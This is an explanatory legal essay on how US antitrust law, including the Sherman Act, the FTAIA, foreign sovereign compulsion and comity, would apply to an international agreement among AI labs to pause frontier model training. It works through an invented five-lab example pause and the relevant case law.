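# Foreign government orders, comity and US antitrust law in an international pause on AI training

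## What is an international training pause, and why is it an antitrust question?

An international training pause is an agreement among AI developers in more than one country to stop training their largest models for a stated time. Training is the stage in which a developer feeds large amounts of data through a model and adjusts it until it performs well. For the biggest models, a single training run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Developers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic a computer performs, so a pause can set a ceiling on that number. Participants can still train models below the ceiling and keep their existing models on the market, but they give up training the next, larger model during the pause.

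The companies that would have to agree to a pause are frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the most capable level and compete for the same customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust statute, forbids agreements in unreasonable restraint of trade, and a promise among rivals not to build a better product closely resembles one. If some of the participants are foreign companies acting on their own governments' orders, an American court must also decide how much weight to give those orders.

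### Why proponents want several countries

In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all AI labs to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab stopped. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead (2026) argues that this was because no lab could be sure the others would follow.

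Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, took up the idea again in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*. The piece is about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that nobody had achieved this yet, but reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company was merging by May 2026, and that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably finish on their own was doubling about every four months. It wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, so that public institutions and alignment research (work on making AI systems act as their makers intend) could keep up. It expected to stop its own frontier work if the other leading developers verifiably did the same.

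The pause would have to be international because of the conditions Anthropic attached. If one lab paused alone, only the front-runner would change, and everyone may be less safe than before if the least cautious developers used the time to catch up. A meaningful pause would therefore require several well-funded labs "in multiple countries" to stop on the same terms and be able to check on each other. Checking is hard because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and its inputs have many innocent uses, and anyone who kept training in secret might take the lead. Fortune (2026) reported that lab employees made a similar request in a July 2026 letter, asking for tools, built with international coordination, that could confirm a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Both documents reflect an old worry that a purely American pause would let China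 win the race.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can verify its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
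3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that proves possible. The New Indian Express, in *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, describes this step as a ladder of four levels, with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons at the bottom and a full pause at the top.

The antitrust risk is mostly in the second step, where competitors make promises to each other. In the first step, a company gives evaluators access without promising its rivals anything, and in the third, the parties are governments. Amodei conceded that some of the coordination between companies is "legally challenging, and will require government support". The law firm Holland & Knight pointed to a footnote in which he mentions government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. It also listed what the companies might agree to limit: the computing power used for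 training, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems.

Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, said that legislation takes time and AI is moving quickly, so companies should work together voluntarily in the meantime. The antitrust exposure arises in that interval, when companies act together before any statute tells them to.

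Amodei does not favour a training pause. He wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The two most important governments are not close to a pause either. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, the Chinese state-backed newspaper dismissed his September essay as a "Cold War playbook" and President Trump brushed aside calls to slow down, although Washington has since taken steps towards an AI incident hotline with Beijing. For antitrust purposes, however, pacing and pausing differ less than the words suggest. A ceiling on the size of training runs could be called either, and an agreement among rivals to slow down still restricts output, though by less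 than an agreement to stop.

### What Section 1 forbids

The text of Section 1 bans any contract, combination or conspiracy that restrains trade among the American states or with foreign nations. Read literally, that would outlaw most business contracts, since nearly every contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court has long limited the ban to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must therefore prove that the defendants made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

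An agreement does not have to be in writing. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes the Justice Department's manual on criminal cases, under which an understanding or "meeting of the minds" between at least two competitors is enough. The manual also treats the agreement itself as the offence, whether or not anybody acted on it. A lab that signed a pause and then secretly trained anyway could not use its cheating as a defence.

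Companies that decide independently have not made an agreement, even if they watch one another and end up doing the same thing. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court declined to treat parallel conduct alone as a conspiracy. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Section 1 does not apply to that delay if no rival promised anything in return. A company takes more legal risk when it says publicly that it would stop if its rivals stopped, although the statement by itself commits nobody. Holland & Knight noted that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined Amodei's call for a slowdown the day he published it. If labs later stopped together, a plaintiff's lawyer would probably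 start the case for a conspiracy with those statements.

Courts have two main methods for deciding the second point, whether an agreement is unreasonable. Some kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means the court condemns them without asking what the particular agreement did to the market or why the parties made it. The Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about television rights to college football, that such practices are very probably anticompetitive. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, looking at the nature of the restraint, its history and the reasons for it, and weighing its benefits to competition against its harm. The choice of method may decide the case for a lab, because a judge would consider the lab's explanation only under the rule of reason.

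A training pause obviously risks falling under the per se rule. Felstead counts limits on "production, development, or availability" as output restrictions, and a pause limits development, even though customers buy access to models rather than training runs. He also records two situations in which courts have declined to apply the per se rule. The first is when judges have little experience with the type of arrangement, which is surely true of a pause on AI training. The second is when an industry's product could not exist unless competitors agreed on some things, as football teams must agree on the size of the field. This second argument looks weak for AI labs, which plainly can build models without agreeing on anything. Even if the labs escaped the per se rule, they could still lose, as the NCAA did over its television plan.

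Safety is a doubtful justification even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would produce dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition gives better results and an industry could not reopen the question. No court has had to decide whether frontier AI is different, but Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable. The possible harms are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction, which Felstead thinks may make frontier AI different in kind.

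The labs' motives would also come up. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an article in The American Conservative, argued that pacing would enrich incumbents such as Anthropic at the expense of newcomers. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in China, pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing only days before its June essay. A plaintiff would stress both points under the rule of reason, where the purpose of a restraint is part of the inquiry, but neither would matter under the per se rule.

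Four kinds of plaintiff can bring an antitrust case. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue in civil court, and only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Private parties can also sue, and they bring most of the cases, partly because those who win recover treble damages, or three times their proven loss. If business customers proved that a pause had cost them $200 million, the labs would owe $600 million. So even if the Justice Department and the FTC left a pause alone, state attorneys general and customers could still sue. Felstead argues that the prospect of years of litigation may be enough to deter a lab's general counsel, even if the lab would have won.

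### A pause that works is a pause that a plaintiff can prove

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published the most detailed pause proposal that Felstead examines. Under their proposal, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. Other developers receive notice and stop work on similar models. The developers then study the problem, add safeguards, and resume work only once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

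Alaga and Schuett proposed four versions of this scheme, and the antitrust risk differs sharply among them. If each lab pauses voluntarily, under public pressure alone, there is no agreement and little antitrust risk. If the labs sign a contract with each other, the risk is considerable, because a court may see the contract as a plain restriction of output. In a third version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells the other labs when to stop. This is easier to defend than a contract among the labs, though one lab's failed test would still halt another lab's work. If a law requires the pause, Felstead sees no violation, because a company that obeys a legal command is not conspiring with anyone.

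His central argument is that the features that make a pause hold also prove an agreement. Rivals will trust a pause only if it includes firm commitments, a duty to notify, verification and a penalty for defecting. A plaintiff could present the commitments as the agreement, the notices as its terms, and the inspection records as evidence that competitors policed each other. The labs could not easily keep such records to a minimum, because verification has to rely on people and logs inside the data centre. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks like one answering questions about recipes, as The New Indian Express put it. A pause loose enough to escape Section 1 might be about as effective as the 2023 letter.

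Legal compulsion is the way out of this problem, and Felstead considers an act of Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Compulsion works well when one legislature can command every participant, but an international pause includes participants that Congress does not govern. Some of them may be under government orders, while others have only promised to pause.

### The example pause

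An invented example helps to keep these situations apart. Two American labs, one European lab and two Chinese labs agree that for twelve months none of them will start a training run above 10^27 floating-point operations (a one followed by 27 zeros). They report their largest planned runs to a joint inspector, who tells all five if one of them breaks the limit. Some months later, American companies that buy access to the labs' models sue all five in a federal court. The companies claim that they would be paying less for stronger models if the labs had kept competing.

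The example pause comes in three versions, which differ in what obliges each lab to stop.

| Version | The two American labs | The European lab and the two Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|
| A: private agreement | Their promise to the other labs | Their promise to the other labs |
| B: foreign orders | Their promise to the other labs | The same promise, and an order from their own government |
| C: treaty and statutes | An American statute that carries out the treaty | Their own jurisdiction's statute that carries out the treaty |

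Version A is the contract among labs that Felstead considers very risky, with foreign signatories added. Version C is close to his pause by legal requirement, assuming Congress passes an implementing statute, which would give the treaty's obligations force in US courts. Version B is awkward because all five labs made the same promise, but only the three foreign labs can tell the court that their governments left them no choice.

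A court with the customers' complaint in front of it would meet the legal questions in roughly this order:

1. **Reach.** Does the Sherman Act apply to a lab that declines to train a model in Europe or China? The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 limits the Sherman Act's reach over foreign commerce.
2. **Compulsion.** If the Act does apply, does a foreign government's order excuse the lab that obeyed it? Lawyers call this defence foreign sovereign compulsion.
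3. **Comity.** If the order is no excuse, should the court still decline to hear the case, out of respect for the other state's laws and interests?
4. **Remaining defendants.** If the foreign labs leave the case on any of these grounds, what happens to the two American labs, which agreed to the same limit and had no order from anyone?

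## Does US antitrust law reach a lab that stops training abroad?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers trade with foreign nations, so a lab is not exempt merely because its data centre is in Hangzhou or Paris. Early in the twentieth century the Supreme Court was reluctant to apply the Act to conduct abroad, but the law changed in 1945 with *Alcoa*, a case against the Aluminum Company of America. Judge Learned Hand wrote that Congress had not meant to punish conduct "which has no consequences within the United States". He read the Act as reaching foreign conduct only if the companies intended to affect American commerce and did affect it. The Supreme Court confirmed this effects test in *Hartford Fire v. California* (1993), requiring "some substantial effect in the United States". The test depends on where the harm fell, so a pause in China could be covered if it harmed American customers.

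### How the 1982 statute works

By 1982 courts were using several versions of the effects test. Congress passed the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act (FTAIA) to give businesses a single standard, and also to leave American exporters free to make arrangements that hurt only foreign markets. Judges often complain about the drafting, but the statute comes down to four rules:

1. The Sherman Act generally does not apply to conduct involving trade or commerce with foreign nations.
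2. This exclusion does not cover import commerce, so imports stay under the ordinary effects test.
3. Other foreign conduct comes back under the Sherman Act if it has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on American domestic commerce, on imports, or on an American exporter's business.
4. That effect must also give rise to a Sherman Act claim. When a private party sues, courts ask whether the American effect was the proximate cause of the plaintiff's own injury, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count.

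The rule on imports matters most to a foreign company with American customers. Judge Wood (2012) explained it in *Minn-Chem v. Agrium*, a case about a cartel in potash, a mineral used in fertiliser. When an American company buys directly from a foreign cartel member, the sale is import commerce, which the FTAIA leaves subject to the Sherman Act. Wood wrote that foreigners who want to earn money from selling goods or services in American markets should expect to comply with American law. She also pointed out that the FTAIA binds the Justice Department and the FTC as well as private plaintiffs.

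The fourth rule bars most foreign customers from suing. In the Supreme Court's *F. Hoffmann-La Roche Ltd v. Empagran S.A.* (2004), buyers of vitamins accused manufacturers and distributors of fixing prices in the United States and in other countries. Some of the buyers were foreign companies that had bought abroad. The Court assumed that the harm to them was independent of the harm to American buyers and held that they could not sue. The Congressional Research Service noted in *FTAIA Limits Availability of U.S. Courts to Foreign Antitrust Plaintiffs* (2005) that such a claim fails even if an American buyer has a good claim against the same cartel.

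The Court reached this result partly through comity, or respect for other states' laws and interests. The law professor Edward Cavanagh wrote in an abstract that the Court relied less on parsing the statute than on presuming that Congress does not mean to interfere with other sovereigns when its words are vague. Other countries have their own competition laws and may protect their customers differently. But the Court also called it reasonable to apply US law to foreign conduct that injures Americans. Comity in *Empagran* therefore helps a foreign lab if a German customer sues it, but does little for it against the American companies that sue in the example pause.

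The line between foreign and American buyers is less clear after *Seagate Technology LLC v. NHK Spring Co., Ltd.*, a decision Judge Lee (2026) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. NHK, a Japanese manufacturer, had pleaded guilty to fixing the price of a small hard-drive part. Seagate's subsidiaries in Thailand and Singapore bought nearly all of these parts abroad, but a Seagate team in Minnesota negotiated the prices and told the subsidiaries what to pay. Lee held that the parts were not import commerce because they entered the United States only inside finished drives. But he accepted that an inflated price agreed in the United States could be the proximate cause of the subsidiaries' losses, and sent the case back for the trial court to examine the evidence.

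Goldstein, Rudofsky and colleagues (2026) stressed how weak the case's connection to the United States was. NHK asked the Supreme Court in June 2026 to review the decision. Seagate opposed review in July, arguing that a ruling on such a "unique record" would not bring a flood of foreign lawsuits (MLex, *Seagate opposes US high court review of antitrust case against NHK*, 2026). If the decision stands, an American multinational that negotiates one worldwide contract for AI models might be able to sue over what its foreign subsidiaries paid, as well as over its own purchases.

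### A restraint on a foreign developer

Courts disagree most about what makes an effect "direct". The appeals case closest to a training pause is *United States v. LSL Biotechnologies* (2004), which involved tomato seeds. Judges Tallman and Aldisert disagreed about whether the effect in that case was direct.

In 1983 LSL, an American seed company, and Hazera, an Israeli one, signed a contract to develop tomatoes that would stay fresh longer after ripening on the vine. They succeeded by breeding a particular gene into the seeds, and LSL obtained the patent. The new tomatoes did well in Mexico, whose growers came to dominate the American market for fresh winter tomatoes. After a dispute between the partners led to litigation in Israel, they added a clause that barred Hazera, once the contract ended, from developing, producing or marketing tomatoes with long-shelf-life qualities, subject to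 narrow exceptions. A later amendment let Hazera sell some other seeds in North America but kept the ban on long-shelf-life seeds there. The ban took effect in 1996.

The Justice Department sued in 2000, alleging that LSL and its partners held more than 70 per cent of the relevant seed market. It argued that the clause harmed Americans because Hazera would be less likely to invent better seeds and LSL might be able to charge more for its own. The trial court dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal by two votes to one.

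Writing for the majority, Tallman borrowed a definition from the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which governs when people can sue foreign states. Under that statute an effect is direct if it follows "as an immediate consequence" of what the defendant did. Tallman concluded that the delay of possible innovations was not a direct effect because it depended on "uncertain intervening developments". Hazera had not yet produced a suitable seed for North America, and nobody knew whether it could do so without infringing LSL's patent. There was also no sign that Hazera was better placed than Monsanto or Novartis, which remained free to compete. The claim about prices failed because the government had no evidence that LSL had raised them or would do so.

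Tallman did allow that, in other cases, excluding a foreign competitor might have a direct effect. It might if the competitor already had the product. It might also have one before any product existed, for example if the exclusion led companies already in the market to spend less on research and development.

Aldisert, dissenting, thought "direct" should describe a close causal relationship, much like proximate cause in tort law. He considered the effect direct because the seeds would be grown into tomatoes for American shops. He also disputed that Hazera's prospects were speculative. According to the government, Hazera had already bred long-shelf-life tomatoes for Europe and the Mediterranean without using the patented gene. If it had produced none for North America, that was because the clause forbade it. And LSL would have had little reason to insist on the clause if it had thought Hazera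 unlikely to succeed. This last argument is strong, and it applies with some force to AI labs, which would be unlikely to negotiate a pause over models they did not expect to be able to build.

Aldisert's dissent also cited a Ninth Circuit precedent against applying the per se rule to conduct in another country, so a court in that circuit might have to consider a foreign lab's reasons for pausing. This might not help much, because two of the five labs in the example pause would be stopping their training in the United States.

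### The looser test

In *Minn-Chem*, the Seventh Circuit rejected the Ninth Circuit's definition. The seven producers accounted for about 71 per cent of the world's potash. The American buyers alleged that the producers cut output together, negotiated higher prices in Brazil, India and China, then used those prices as benchmarks for sales to the United States. Prices rose at least sixfold between 2003 and 2008.

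Wood held that an effect is direct if there is "a reasonably proximate causal nexus" between the conduct and the effect. She thought the Ninth Circuit had borrowed its definition too quickly. The immunities statute requires only a direct effect, whereas the FTAIA also requires the effect to be substantial and reasonably foreseeable. Adding a requirement of immediacy would make the test stricter than the text allows. It would also leave the provision with few cases to cover, since the most immediate cases are ordinary imports, which the FTAIA does not exclude in the first place.

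The Second Circuit adopted the same test in New York in *Lotes Co., Ltd. v. Hon Hai Precision Industry Co.* (2014), with the support of the Justice Department and the FTC. Lotes, a Taiwanese maker of USB connectors with factories in China, claimed that competitors were using patents to drive it out of the market, and that computer prices in America would rise as a result. Lotes still lost, because its exclusion came before any rise in American prices, so the American effect could not have caused its injury. The looser reading of "direct" therefore does not weaken the fourth rule.

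*The FTAIA's "Domestic Effects" Exception*, among others, defends the Ninth Circuit's test, and the Supreme Court has not settled the matter. Wood's reading seems better because it gives each of Congress's three adjectives its own meaning. But the Ninth Circuit's test still binds trial courts in California, where several leading American labs have their headquarters, so customers who can choose where to sue would probably prefer New York or Chicago.

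*LSL* may also be less of an obstacle to plaintiffs than it looks. In that case, the Ninth Circuit treated the FTAIA as a limit on the court's power to hear a case, which let the trial judge weigh evidence at the outset. The Ninth Circuit has since joined the Second and Seventh Circuits in treating it as part of what the plaintiff must prove. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a complaint at the start now assumes that its factual allegations are true, as long as they are plausible. Customers who set out in detail which model a lab was about to train might therefore avoid dismissal and be able to demand the lab's internal documents.

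### Two Chinese labs in the example pause

Suppose one of the two Chinese labs sells American companies access to its models. The other only publishes its model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training, which anyone can download and use for free.

The first lab is well within reach of US antitrust law because it sells a service directly to American buyers, which is import commerce on Wood's reasoning. The lab would reply that it kept selling access throughout the pause and restricted only training in China. Courts have not decided whether that distinction works for AI, but it looks weak because labs train new models largely to sell access to them, and this lab already has American customers.

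If a court accepted the distinction, the customers would have to show a direct effect. They probably could under the looser test, because few steps separate a cancelled model from a worse choice for the lab's own customers. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, the lab would argue that its next model was as hypothetical as Hazera's seed. The customers would reply that Hazera's strongest rivals stayed free to innovate, whereas the example pause stops five labs at once. The pause is also close to Tallman's own example of a direct effect, because companies already in the American market would spend less on developing new products.

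The second lab has a much better defence. It sells nothing to Americans, so there may be no import commerce, and nobody can be overcharged for a free model. The customers would have to argue that the lab would have finished a stronger model and published its weights, American companies would have used it, and the sellers of paid models would then have cut their prices. A court using the Ninth Circuit's test would very likely find this chain of events too long.

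*Minn-Chem* helps the customers more. Canpotex, a Canadian marketing company that three of the producers owned jointly, sold no potash in the United States, yet Wood held that its supply cuts elsewhere could have a direct effect there. But American prices had allegedly followed foreign ones almost immediately, and other members of the cartel were selling to Americans. The customers could show that other participants in the pause sell to Americans, but would struggle to show that American prices followed foreign ones so quickly. If the lab lost, it might still owe a large sum, because members of an antitrust conspiracy are generally liable for the whole loss, including what customers overpaid to other members. Wood left open whether Section 1 covers a participant like Canpotex that sells nothing in the United States.

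### Why a missing model is harder to prove than a raised price

A buyer who paid a price fixed by a cartel can start from an invoice and estimate what the price would have been under competition. The potash buyers could point to an increase of $20 a ton for some foreign customers in May 2004 and an identical increase in the United States soon after. Customers of a lab that never began a training run would have no such evidence. They would have to show that the run would have worked, how much better the resulting model would have been, and that the lab would have released it in the United States during the twelve-month pause. They would then have to put a dollar value on their loss. A run can fail, a finished model can turn out too dangerous to release, and the US government might keep a Chinese model off the market.

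Still, a larger AI model is less speculative than a tomato that nobody has bred, because labs plan their biggest training runs well in advance. In the example pause, they report those plans to the joint inspector, and customers who obtained the reports would have a list of what each lab had intended to train. The labs would also have justified the pause by saying that more powerful models were on the way, which would help the customers.

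The customers' easier claim is about models already on sale. Without new releases to compete against, a lab has less reason to cut the price of its current model, and an economist could check whether prices stopped falling when the pause began. If they did, the customers would have the evidence that was missing in *LSL*, where the government alleged only that the company "may" be able to charge more.

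An order from Beijing would not take a lab outside the FTAIA, because the statute has no exception for foreign government orders. But the order could weaken the customers' proof. If the Chinese government would have stopped the lab anyway, the lab can argue that its promise to the other four labs made no difference to anyone in America.

### Bringing the lab into court

Even if the Sherman Act covers a foreign lab's conduct, a US court needs personal jurisdiction, which is authority over the lab itself. The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits that authority. Under *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), a company can be sued over claims unrelated to its local activities only where it is "at home", normally where it is incorporated or has its main place of business. A European or Chinese lab will rarely be at home in the United States.

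Customers would therefore rely on specific jurisdiction, which requires them to show that the lab deliberately directed its business at the place where they are suing and that their claim arises from or relates to that business. It must also be fair to make the lab defend itself there. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let a New Jersey court hear an injured worker's claim against an English manufacturer. The company had sought American sales through a distributor but had not aimed at New Jersey in particular.

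Antitrust plaintiffs have an advantage over that worker. The Clayton Act, which lets private parties sue for treble damages, has its own rules on serving corporate defendants, and several appeals courts therefore consider a company's dealings with the United States as a whole when deciding whether they have jurisdiction. The Supreme Court may have made jurisdiction easier to establish in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), when it held that due process limits the jurisdiction of federal courts less tightly than that of state courts. But that case concerned a statute for victims of terrorism, and the Court did not decide how far the principle goes.

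A lab that signs contracts with American companies and takes their money would have trouble objecting to a US court's personal jurisdiction. A lab that only posts its weights on a website open worldwide has a better argument, unless the customers suing it can show another connection to the United States, such as negotiations over the pause held in San Francisco. Some courts, including the Second Circuit, will also attribute to a foreign company what its fellow conspirators did in the United States to further the conspiracy.

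The customers must also deliver the lawsuit formally. For a company in China, they generally have to go through the Chinese authorities under the Hague Service Convention, because China does not accept service by post. The Second Circuit recorded in *Lotes* that the plaintiff never managed to serve the only Chinese manufacturer among the defendants, and that the case went ahead without it.

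## When does a foreign government's order excuse a firm?

A foreign lab that is subject to the Sherman Act can still plead foreign sovereign compulsion, a defence for companies that restrained trade because a foreign government ordered them to. A lab that proves the defence is not liable, even for conduct that a court would otherwise condemn per se.

Judges and officials give two reasons for the defence. The first is fairness to a company caught between conflicting commands. An antitrust violation exposes it to treble damages. If the Justice Department prosecutes, the company also risks a fine of up to $100 million and its managers up to ten years in prison, according to the *Antitrust Guidelines for International Enforcement and Cooperation* (2017), which the department issued with the FTC. But the company may lose its licence to operate if it disobeys its own government. The second reason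 is respect for the state that gave the order. Governments regulate business in their own territory, and an American judgment against a company for obeying would penalise the government's policy as well as the company.

These reasons can conflict. A government may care deeply about a policy and still leave companies free to ignore it. Respect for that government would favour excusing a company that followed the policy, but fairness would not, because the company had a choice. Courts refuse the defence in that situation, so the defence depends more on whether the company had a choice than on how much the policy matters to the foreign state.

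### An oil boycott ordered from Caracas

The leading case in which the defence succeeded is *Interamerican Refining Corp. v. Texaco Maracaibo, Inc.* (1970), from the federal district court in Delaware. Interamerican planned to process cheap Venezuelan crude oil at a refinery in Bayonne, New Jersey. It could avoid American import quotas and tariffs if it exported its products or sold them as ship's fuel in New York harbour. In early 1960 it received three shipments through a trader, Amoco, which bought the oil from Supven and Monven, two companies with Venezuelan concessions. In March Amoco told Interamerican there would be no more shipments.

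The Venezuelan government had several objections to the refinery. One of its main shareholders, Miguel Moreno, had been secretary of the junta that took power after the 1948 coup, and its chief executive had called President Betancourt "the Lenin of Latin America". Officials also worried that Interamerican would depress prices and send oil to what they considered unnatural markets, such as Canada and Europe. A commission of the oil ministry summoned Monven and Supven and told them that no more Venezuelan oil was to reach Interamerican. Companies that broke the commission's rules could lose the right to export oil, which happened to Supven for a time that August.

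Interamerican closed the refinery in August 1960 and later sued its former suppliers for treble damages, alleging that they had conspired to boycott it. Chief Judge Caleb Wright ruled for all the defendants without a trial. He reasoned that companies have to obey when a nation compels a trade practice, so "acts of business become effectively acts of the sovereign". The Sherman Act, he added, applies to persons and corporations, not to sovereigns. Without the defence, an American company that received such an order abroad would have to choose which of the two countries to do business in, and Wright did not think Congress had intended that.

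Interamerican objected that the order did not count because it was only spoken. A Venezuelan lawyer swore that the minister had no power to ban sales to anyone, and that an official's order bound nobody until the government published it in the official gazette. Wright refused to consider this because, in his view, a court may ask only whether a foreign official existed and gave the order. Two oil executives testified that officials had told them to stop, and Interamerican's own emissary had heard much the same from the minister. Wright wrote that the companies did not have to show that "agents stood with guns at the wharves", and it made no difference that the ministry's weekly bulletin described them as having "agreed to suspend" certain shipments.

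He did give weight to the defendants' good faith. They had a surplus of cheap crude and good reason to sell it, and they had urged Interamerican to send someone who understood Venezuelan politics to get the ban lifted. Labs in the example pause would have a harder time showing good faith, because they promised each other to stop and their customers would argue that the foreign labs welcomed the order.

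Amoco won even though the commission had given its order to Supven and Monven, but Amoco had run out of suitable oil to deliver. An American lab would have a weaker case for relying on Beijing's order to Chinese labs, because it could go on training models regardless of that order.

### A command with a penalty behind it

A company that merely has permission to restrain trade cannot use the defence. The main authority is *Continental Ore Co. v. Union Carbide Corp.* (1962), a Supreme Court case about vanadium, a metal used in making steel. Continental had shipped a vanadium product to a Canadian customer every month since March 1942. In early 1943 Canada's Metals Controller, appointed to secure strategic materials during the war, made Union Carbide's Canadian subsidiary his agent, with discretion to buy vanadium and allocate it among Canadian industries. Continental lost its Canadian business,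 and it offered to prove that Union Carbide and another American producer had divided its share between them.

The trial judge kept this evidence from the jury because he thought the matter lay wholly within the Canadian government's control. The appeals court agreed that the subsidiary had acted "as an arm of the Canadian Government". The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed with both and ordered a new trial. It saw no sign that the Controller or any other official had told the subsidiary to stop buying from Continental, or would have approved of a joint effort to monopolise vanadium. The subsidiary had used its own discretion, allegedly on its parent's instructions. Canadian law allowed what it did, but an act that is legal in itself can still be part of an illegal scheme.

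The distinction matters for an AI regulator with broad powers. Suppose a European government authorised its lab to agree on "appropriate limits" with competitors, and the lab chose 10^27 floating-point operations. The lab's position would be much the same as that of Union Carbide's subsidiary, because the lab chose the number itself. If the government set the number and threatened to fine the lab for exceeding it, the lab's position would be much closer to that of the oil companies.

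Several courts have also distinguished conduct that foreign law requires from conduct it only permits. In a 1962 case about a collective agreement in the Swiss watch industry, a federal court in New York held that the agreement could be a conspiracy even though Swiss law permitted it. The judge added that if Swiss law had required the defendants' conduct, the court "could indeed do nothing". In *Mannington Mills, Inc. v. Congoleum Corporation* (1979), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, went further and denied the defence to any company that could legally have refused what the foreign government wanted. Pressure from other companies is no excuse either, so a lab that joined the pause because its competitors threatened to cut it off from chips would still be a participant.

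The rule in *Mannington Mills* is hard to reconcile with *Interamerican*. To decide whether a company could legally have refused, a judge must examine foreign law, and Wright had ruled out that inquiry once the order was proved. One solution is to separate an order's validity from its consequences. An American court can leave Venezuelan courts to decide whether a minister exceeded his powers, and still ask what would have happened to a company that ignored him. Wright might not have accepted even this, but it fits the purpose of the defence better, since a company that could have refused without penalty was not forced to choose between two countries' laws. The main issue in the later Vitamin C litigation was how an American court should determine what the foreign law required.

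### An order for the conduct in dispute

The government must also have ordered the conduct that the plaintiff complains about. *Mannington Mills* shows how a real government act can fail this test. Congoleum held patents in the United States and about 26 other countries on a type of embossed vinyl flooring. Its competitor Mannington claimed that Congoleum had obtained the foreign patents by misleading patent offices about test results and other matters, then used them to keep American companies out of those markets. Congoleum replied that only a government can grant a patent.

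Judge Weis answered that the governments had granted the patents but had not made Congoleum refuse Mannington a licence. He wrote that a foreign decree excuses a firm only if it is "basic and fundamental" to the alleged violation, not peripheral to it. He called the grant of a flooring patent essentially ministerial, meaning routine administration rather than a considered decision of national policy. The Third Circuit therefore reversed the dismissal, but told the trial court to consider whether comity was a reason not to hear the suit.

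In version B of the example pause, this requirement could cause more trouble than the need for a command. Suppose Beijing orders its two labs not to start any run above the limit. The order does not tell the labs to promise anything to their American rivals or to report their planned runs to a joint inspector, and the customers would base their complaint on the promise and the reports. On damages, the Chinese labs could still argue that the order would have stopped the training anyway, but the agreement itself is the offence. A government that wanted to protect its labs would do better to order them explicitly to join the pause and report to the inspector.

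A company cannot use a foreign government's order as a defence if it asked for the order. In *United States v. Sisal Sales* (1927), a group of companies and banks gained control over American imports of sisal, a fibre used for rope, with the help of laws they had obtained in Mexico and Yucatán. The Supreme Court held that they were still liable because their own deliberate acts had brought about the result in the United States. Wright relied on this precedent when he noted that nobody had shown that the oil companies procured the Venezuelan order. He thought that if a defendant had induced the order, that would be evidence of a conspiracy.

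This creates a problem for labs that want governments involved. Asking a legislature for a law is ordinarily lawful even if the law would hurt competitors, as the Supreme Court held in a 1961 case about a publicity campaign by railways against truckers. Lobbying for a mandatory pause therefore probably doesn't violate the Sherman Act. But a lab that first agreed with its competitors to stop, and then asked its government to turn the agreement into an order, would have trouble claiming that the order made it stop. Its claim would be stronger if the order came before any agreement, and stronger still if the officials who issued it had their own reasons for doing so.

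### Where the conduct happens, and what role the government plays

A government can normally compel only what happens in its own territory. In *Interamerican* the harm fell in New Jersey, but the oil companies obeyed the order in Venezuela, where they withheld the oil. Wright quoted a 1955 report by a committee of the US Attorney General, which would have excused companies for fixing prices under a foreign law if the charge concerned prices "solely in that country". The location of the conduct therefore matters more than the location of the injury. A defense that required the injury to be abroad would rarely help defendants, because the FTAIA already bars most cases with no American injury.

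For most training runs, this condition is easy to meet. A Chinese lab that leaves its chips in Hangzhou idle on Beijing's orders is complying within China. But if the European lab rents computing power in Virginia and its government orders it to stop, the order concerns conduct in the United States, and the defence would probably fail for that run. The defence would also be weak if a government told its lab what to charge American customers or to withdraw a model from the American market.

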